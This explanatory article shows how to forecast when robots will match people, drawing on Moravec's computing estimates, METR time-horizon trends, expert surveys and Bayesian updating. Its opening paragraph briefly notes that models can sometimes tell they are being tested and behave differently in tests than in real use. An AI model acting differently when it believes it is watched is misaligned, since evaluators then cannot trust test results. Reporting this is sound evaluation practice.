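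The results might not carry over to real kitchens, because models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. OpenAI found that some models respected warnings more often in real use than in tests. Testers would therefore need to repeat some of the episodes with a physical robot during ordinary work.

Announcing the points also makes the judgement easier than it would be in a care home, where nobody says in advance how much each object matters. A harder version would leave out the points and give the robot only the information a good carer would have, such as a resident's remark that the dish belonged to her mother.

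## How to forecast whether and when robots will surpass people

Today's robots can't reliably put a dish in a rack, but many people think it is only a matter of time before robots can do that and everything else people do. Their argument has three premises:

1. The human brain is a physical system.
2. Nothing known prevents a machine from matching it.
3. Research will continue.

If all three are true, machines should eventually match people. They would probably then surpass them, since engineers can build computers bigger than a human brain.

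### Does it have to happen?

The first premise has strong support, since alcohol, anaesthetics and strokes change how people think by changing the brain. The argument is about what robots will be able to do, so it needs only the brain's control of behaviour to be physical. It doesn't have to settle whether the mind is itself physical or, as someone who believes in a non-physical mind could say, only depends on the brain.

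The second premise is harder to check. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), Moravec defended it by arguing that computers can simulate physical law, as they already do for car crashes and the forces inside protons. He said he would be proved wrong if robots had enough computing power to match a whole brain but still lacked some human or animal skill. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued since 1989 that mathematical understanding depends on physical processes no computer can simulate. Few specialists agree, and even if he is right, engineers might build a machine that uses the same processes.

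A more practical worry is that something can be possible to simulate in principle and still take more computing power than anyone will ever have. It is somewhat reassuring that evolution produced a brain that runs on about 20 watts, along with the hands to go with it. This shows that such a machine is physically possible, but not that people will find a way to build one.

The third premise sounds modest but needs more than continued funding. Money for AI research dried up in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and governments could restrict the work. Even uninterrupted research has to keep a reasonable chance of success. Suppose that in any year researchers have a chance h of achieving human-level robots if they haven't already. The chance that they succeed within n years is

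1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

If h is 5% every year, they are more likely than not to succeed within 14 years. At 1%, that takes 69 years, and at 0.1%, nearly 700. In all three cases, success is practically certain in the long run. But if h starts at 10% and halves every year because the remaining problems keep getting harder, their chance of ever succeeding is only about 19%.

The argument gives good reason to think that human-level robots are possible, and fairly good reason to expect them some day. We can't use it to predict when they will arrive, because its premises are true whether h is 5% or 0.1%. Forecasters need evidence about the speed of progress, and the oldest such evidence is the growth of computing power.

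### Moravec's estimate

By 1999 Moravec had raised his estimate of the computing power needed to rival a brain. He still scaled it up from the retina, because researchers understand it well and he had spent years writing programs that do similar work:

1. The retina detects edges and motion in about a million tiny regions of the image, about ten times a second in each. That makes 10 million detections a second.
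2. Efficient software needs at least 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
3. The retina's processing circuitry weighs about 0.02 grams and the brain about 1,500, which is 75,000 times as much.
4. Multiplying the two gives 75 trillion instructions a second, which he rounded to 100 trillion.

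The third step is the weakest because it assumes that a gram of brain does as much computing as a gram of retina. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith reviewed several ways of making the estimate and found that most gave between 10 trillion and 100,000 trillion operations a second. Moravec's figure is near the low end of that range.

An error in the estimate of the computing power needed changes the forecast date less than one might expect. If computers double in power every 18 months to two years, they would take only five to seven more years to reach a target ten times higher, and 15 to 20 more years to reach one a thousand times higher.

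Whether robots have already reached Moravec's figure depends on what counts as an operation. In 2025 Nvidia began selling Jetson Thor, a computer for humanoids and other robots, which it rates at 2,070 trillion operations a second. That is about 20 times what Moravec thought it would take to match a human brain. But one of his instructions could add two ten-digit numbers, while Nvidia counts multiplications and additions of 4-bit numbers, which can have only 16 different values. The rating also assumes the chip can skip half of the work because many of the numbers are zero.

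On ordinary 32-bit numbers, the same computer's graphics processor does about 8 trillion operations a second, less than a tenth of Moravec's figure. The computer's 14 general-purpose processor cores are the part most like the computers he was writing about, and they run at up to 2.6 billion cycles a second. If each core completes three instructions per cycle, together they reach about 109,000 MIPS, close to the 100,000 MIPS that Moravec called "mouselike".

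Depending on which operations are counted, the same robot computer has the estimated computing power of one mouse brain or 20 human brains. The higher estimate, which counts 4-bit operations, is more relevant to the neural networks that control robots, because neural networks often work well with low-precision numbers. But nobody knows how many 4-bit operations do as much useful work as one of Moravec's instructions, so we can't tell from this comparison whether robots have enough computing power.

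### How his forecasts turned out

In 1999 Moravec predicted that by 2010 human-sized robots with lizard-like minds would be able to vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. He expected a freely moving machine with a human's intellectual abilities by 2040.

The forecast for 2010 failed, because no general-purpose robot was dusting or taking out the garbage by then. Robot vacuum cleaners were common, and the forecaster deserves some credit for that, because the same article described a small one that learned its way around a home and returned to a dock to recharge. Some hospitals also had robots that delivered supplies. But these were separate machines for separate jobs. In February 2026, Epoch AI still rated taking out the trash as limited to the laboratory.

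The failure is more informative than an ordinary missed deadline because the hardware arrived on time. Moravec had thought 5,000 MIPS would be enough for these first robots. An updated version of the article, Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), puts the best desktop computers of the day at 50,000 MIPS. The robots didn't exist, so he raised the requirement to 20,000 MIPS and kept the date of 2010. Those computers exceeded the new requirement too, so building the robots evidently took more than computing power.

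The 2040 forecast is still open, but it too leaves little time for software to lag behind hardware. By his estimate, an ordinary computer in 1999 was about a million times too weak. Closing that gap takes about 20 doublings, or 30 to 40 years at one doubling every 18 months to two years, so the hardware would be ready between 2029 and 2039.

In his older schedule, from 1991, he expected robots to be cooking gourmet meals from fresh ingredients by about 2010 and reasoning programs to become "quite superhuman" in the 2030s. Reasoning programs now seem to be ahead of that schedule and robot cooks far behind it. His own paradox would suggest this pattern, so it is odd that he didn't allow more time for cooking.

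Ray Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 also relied heavily on the growth of computing power. Alan Winfield objected in Robohub that this is like expecting a cathedral because you have plenty of marble, when you also need a design and people who know how to build it. That objection fits the record of Moravec's forecasts well. Winfield added that even a robot with the potential for human intelligence might need years to develop it, and so miss 2029. This second objection is much weaker now, because developers can copy a trained model to a new machine in minutes, so only the first copy has to learn.

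Kurzweil made his clearest commitment in 2002, when he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass a demanding conversation test by 2029. He could win the bet with a chatbot that has no body.

### Trends in what AI can do

Instead of measuring computers, forecasters can measure what AI systems accomplish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, has produced the best-known trend of this kind. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon, which they calculate roughly as follows:

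1. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and the researchers record how long each one takes.
2. An AI model attempts the same tasks several times.
3. The researchers fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time people needed.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length of task at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β log₂(h/t))),

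where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't work unattended for two hours. It has about an even chance at tasks that take a person two hours, and it usually finishes much faster than the person would.

The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November 2026 using longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

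The trend is more reliable than any single point on it. METR warns against reading the numbers too precisely. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Long tasks are also expensive to time. For the January 2026 edition, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated how long the others would take.

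Real work may also be harder than the test. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside AI companies shows much shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports him. In October the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their horizon on that work was probably around two or three hours, less than a tenth of a working week. But they had completed only 23% of such tasks in March, so progress on real work is fast too.

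The difference is largest on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful.

### Why the software trend doesn't give a date for robots

A trend in software tasks, however accurate, wouldn't show how fast robots are learning to use their hands. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares several kinds of task. In early 2025, models had time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in mathematics, science questions and programming, doubling every two to six months. Their horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen and clicking were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing about as fast.

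Self-driving is the closest thing in the comparison to ordinary physical work, and it was much slower. Tesla's system doubled its horizon about every 20 months. METR estimated this from the average driving time between disengagements, when the driver takes over. If that average is k minutes and the risk is constant, the chance of driving t minutes without a disengagement is e^(−t/k), which reaches 50% at

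t = k × ln 2.

This is one company's system, measured partly through reports from its users, and METR thinks Waymo's is probably far better.

METR also looked at RLBench, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. METR had no timings of people doing the 18 tasks, so it used the length of the demonstrations instead. Because the tasks are simulated and last only seconds, even a clear trend on them would be weak evidence about whether robots could do a morning's housework.

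The choice of doubling time matters enormously. Suppose a household robot now has a 50% horizon of two minutes, and its owner wants it to do four-hour jobs. It needs 6.9 doublings. The owner probably wants it to succeed far more than half the time as well. With β at 0.6, roughly METR's average for software, the 99% horizon is about 200 times shorter than the 50% one, which adds another 7.7 doublings. Starting from late 2026, the dates would be:

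| Doubling time | Four-hour jobs at 50% success | Four-hour jobs at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Early 2029 | Late 2031 |
| 7 months | Late 2030 | Mid-2035 |
| 20 months | Mid-2038 | Early 2051 |

These dates are only an illustration. METR thinks measuring a 99% horizon would require far more tasks than it has, even for software. But the table shows how somebody could use the same robot and formula to predict either 2029 or 2051.

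A deeper problem with applying the method to robots is that it works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for the machine. That is roughly true of programming, where a long job usually contains more steps that can go wrong, but not of answering questions about videos. METR found that models did almost as well on long videos as on short ones, so a time horizon meant very little. Physical work may be similar. A half-marathon takes a good human runner more than an hour, and robots can already run one. Threading a needle takes a person a few seconds but may be harder for a robot. A robot's time horizon could therefore be seconds or hours, depending on which tasks the testers chose.

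METR (2026) gives a real-world coffee-making horizon of about two minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which sounds as if it solves this problem. The figure comes from a comment on *Can Claude teach me to make coffee*, a post by someone who let the chatbot direct him around his flat by text and photographs. The commenter counted three mistakes that Claude couldn't have recovered from without help. A person would need about seven minutes for the job, so Claude failed once per 2.3 minutes of human working time, and multiplying by ln 2 gives a horizon of 1.6 minutes. The commenter's 95% confidence interval runs from 33 seconds to 8 minutes.

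The joke's two-minute figure is a poor starting point for a forecast about robots, because no robot took part in the experiment. A person opened the cupboards and lit the stove, so the experiment tested the chatbot's vision and planning. It was also a single trial. Other readers later reported that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did the job almost perfectly in their kitchens, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 failed badly.

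Trends in robot performance itself can mislead just as badly. The winning time in the robot 100 metres fell by about 60% in a year, and if it kept falling at that rate for two more years, robots would be running at over 250 km/h.

### What experts and crowds expect

Surveys and forecasting websites give dates directly, but a date is only as useful as the definition behind it. Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has two popular questions about general AI. One is about "weakly general" AI, which has to hold a convincing conversation, do well on a mathematics exam and a language puzzle, and learn an old video game, none of which requires a body. The other is about the "first general AI system", which has to pass a two-hour conversation test, answer expert questions, write programs, and direct a robot to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from instructions.

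The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests. Its definition of AGI is stricter about mental work but mostly leaves out physical work. A system has to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They also asked some of the researchers when machines would be able to do every occupation.

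| Forecast | Does it include physical work? | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI (July 2026) | No | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system (July 2026) | One model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (spring 2026) | Mostly not | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (spring 2026) | Mostly not | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
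| AI Impacts, every task (2023) | Yes | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, every occupation (2023) | Yes | 2116 |

None of these is a forecast that robots will surpass people at physical work. The Metaculus question comes closest, but it requires only one successful demonstration with the model car, so a robot that fails nine times out of ten and works more slowly than a person could still qualify. The four-year gap between the two Metaculus dates doesn't show how long robots need to catch up, because the second question is also harder in other ways.

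The institute's dates are conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert put the chance of that at 80%. Combining the two medians gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so these experts think AGI will more likely than not arrive after 2050 or never.

The last two rows are 69 years apart, yet machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can presumably do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks. The researchers' answers depended heavily on how Grace and colleagues worded the question, which is a reason to be cautious about surveys in general. Their answers also change quickly. A similar survey in 2022 put the "every task" date at 2060, 13 years later than the 2023 survey did.

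Two of the older AI Impacts forecasts about specific physical tasks can now be checked. In 2016 the median researcher expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as an ordinary clothing-store employee by about 2022. In early 2026 the best robots were still about five times slower than a person, even when folding towels. The researchers also expected a two-legged robot to beat the fastest human runners over 5 kilometres of city streets by about 2028. In 2026 a humanoid ran a half-marathon at a pace that would cover 5 kilometres in just under 12 minutes, faster than the human world record.

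The same group was too optimistic about robots' hands and too pessimistic about their legs, so a forecaster can't correct for past errors by moving every expert prediction about robots a few years earlier or later.

People in the industry also disagree. The World Economic Forum's *The hardest advances in robotics are behind us* (2026) takes its title from a quotation by Shao Tianlan, who runs the robotics company Mech-Mind. Daniel Kuepper of Boston Consulting Group expects about 70% of manufacturing operations to be "largely autonomous" by 2050. But Amazon Robotics' chief technologist, Tye Brady, calls manipulation "almost a holy grail", and Daniela Rus of MIT says a robot that can wash dishes or fold clothes might cost half a million dollars. Understanding AI expects the remaining problems to take many years, perhaps decades, and Rodney Brooks is even more sceptical about robot hands.

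These views are more compatible than they sound. Shao is thinking mainly of factories and warehouses, where a robot can be useful without matching a person. Someone could agree with him and still expect robots to need decades to match people at housework.

### Will AI speed up robotics?

Extending any of the trends so far assumes that people will keep doing most of the research. If AI does more of it, progress could become much faster than the past suggests. AI research itself now provides some evidence of this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks. METR concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that roughly 80% of the speed-up came from using AI. It considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible.

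The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away. If that happened, forecasts based on the last ten years of robotics could be much too slow.

METR's result is too weak to support that date. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders must rely largely on METR's judgement. METR also says the measurements, which cover well-defined tasks that are easy to check, may exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic's researchers mostly use the models as assistants. In informal polls, some estimated that AI let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR gave those answers little weight because speeding up one person doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

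Robotics has more work that AI can't easily speed up. Suppose AI makes a share s of a project k times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k),

a formula that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If half of a robotics project is programming and analysis, and AI makes that half ten times faster, the whole project goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did the programming instantly, it would go only twice as fast, because somebody would still have to build the hands, record the data and test the robot.

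Smarter AI can't speed up the hours of operation that safety tests require. By the rule of three, a company that wants to show with 95% confidence that its robots cause fewer than one serious injury per million hours needs about three million hours without an injury. A thousand robots working 20 hours a day would take 150 days, and a major software update might require a new test. Moravec noticed a similar problem in the 1990s, when customers rejected robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs. They wanted six months without trouble.

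People who expect faster progress have good replies. Ten thousand robots could finish the same safety test in 15 days, so the limit is partly money. Better simulators could replace some physical trials, and AI might find learning methods that need far less data, which would make the data gap less important. Language models have also become much faster at programming robots, as Anthropic found with its robot dog.

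These replies are convincing about the direction of the effect but not its size. The share s isn't fixed, since AI could move work from the workshop into the simulator, but simulators are still weakest at friction, cloth and wet dishes. AI will therefore probably bring robot dates forward, but by less than software dates. A milestone 15 years away at the present pace would be about eight years away if all the work went 1.8 times as fast.

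### How to make a forecast and revise it

No single method gives a reliable date, but a reader can still make a useful forecast by combining them:

1. **Define an event that a stranger could judge.** "Robots will be better than people at housework" is too vague. A better version is: "By the end of 2035, outside testers will report that a robot on general sale took out the trash in at least 95 of 100 unfamiliar homes, including tying the bag, with nobody controlling it and in no more than twice the time an adult takes."
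2. **Find the best current result for that event.** For the trash, robots have shown separate parts of the job at about a tenth of human speed. A result for a different task, such as running or programming, is a poor substitute.
3. **Work out dates in more than one way.** Use a fast and a slow doubling time, look at how earlier forecasts for similar tasks turned out, and read surveys only after checking their definitions.
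4. **Give probabilities for several years.** "10% by 2030, 40% by 2035 and 75% by 2045" is more informative than "2037", and it shows how unsure you are.
5. **Decide in advance what would change your mind.** Choose some results that you would expect soon if progress is fast and not if it is slow.
6. **Update when the results come in,** including when nothing happens.

The last two steps are easier with numbers. Suppose you think household robots have a 30% chance of being on a fast path and a 70% chance of being on a slow one. You give the trash forecast an 80% chance of coming true on the fast path and 20% on the slow one, which makes 38% overall. Your early sign is that, by the end of 2027, an outside group will report a 90% success rate at some household chore in unfamiliar homes. You give that a 60% chance on the fast path and 10% on the slow one.

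If the sign appears, the chance that robots are on the fast path becomes

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 72%,

and the trash forecast rises from 38% to about 63%. If it doesn't appear, the chance of the fast path falls to 16% and the forecast to about 30%. The sign was never very likely, so its absence should change your mind less than its arrival would.

A new video from a robot company usually justifies a much smaller update, because companies release impressive videos on both paths. The same goes for a higher score on a programming test. An independent trial in ordinary homes that counts every attempt justifies a large update.

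Once a forecast's date arrives, the forecaster can grade it with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability they gave and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave the event a 38% chance scores 0.38 if it happens and 0.14 if it doesn't. One score is weak evidence of skill, because events that a good forecaster gives a 38% chance will still happen often. But a person who keeps making short-term forecasts about robots handling towels, doors and dishes will find out within a few years whether they tend to expect too much of robots or too little, and can correct their longer forecasts.
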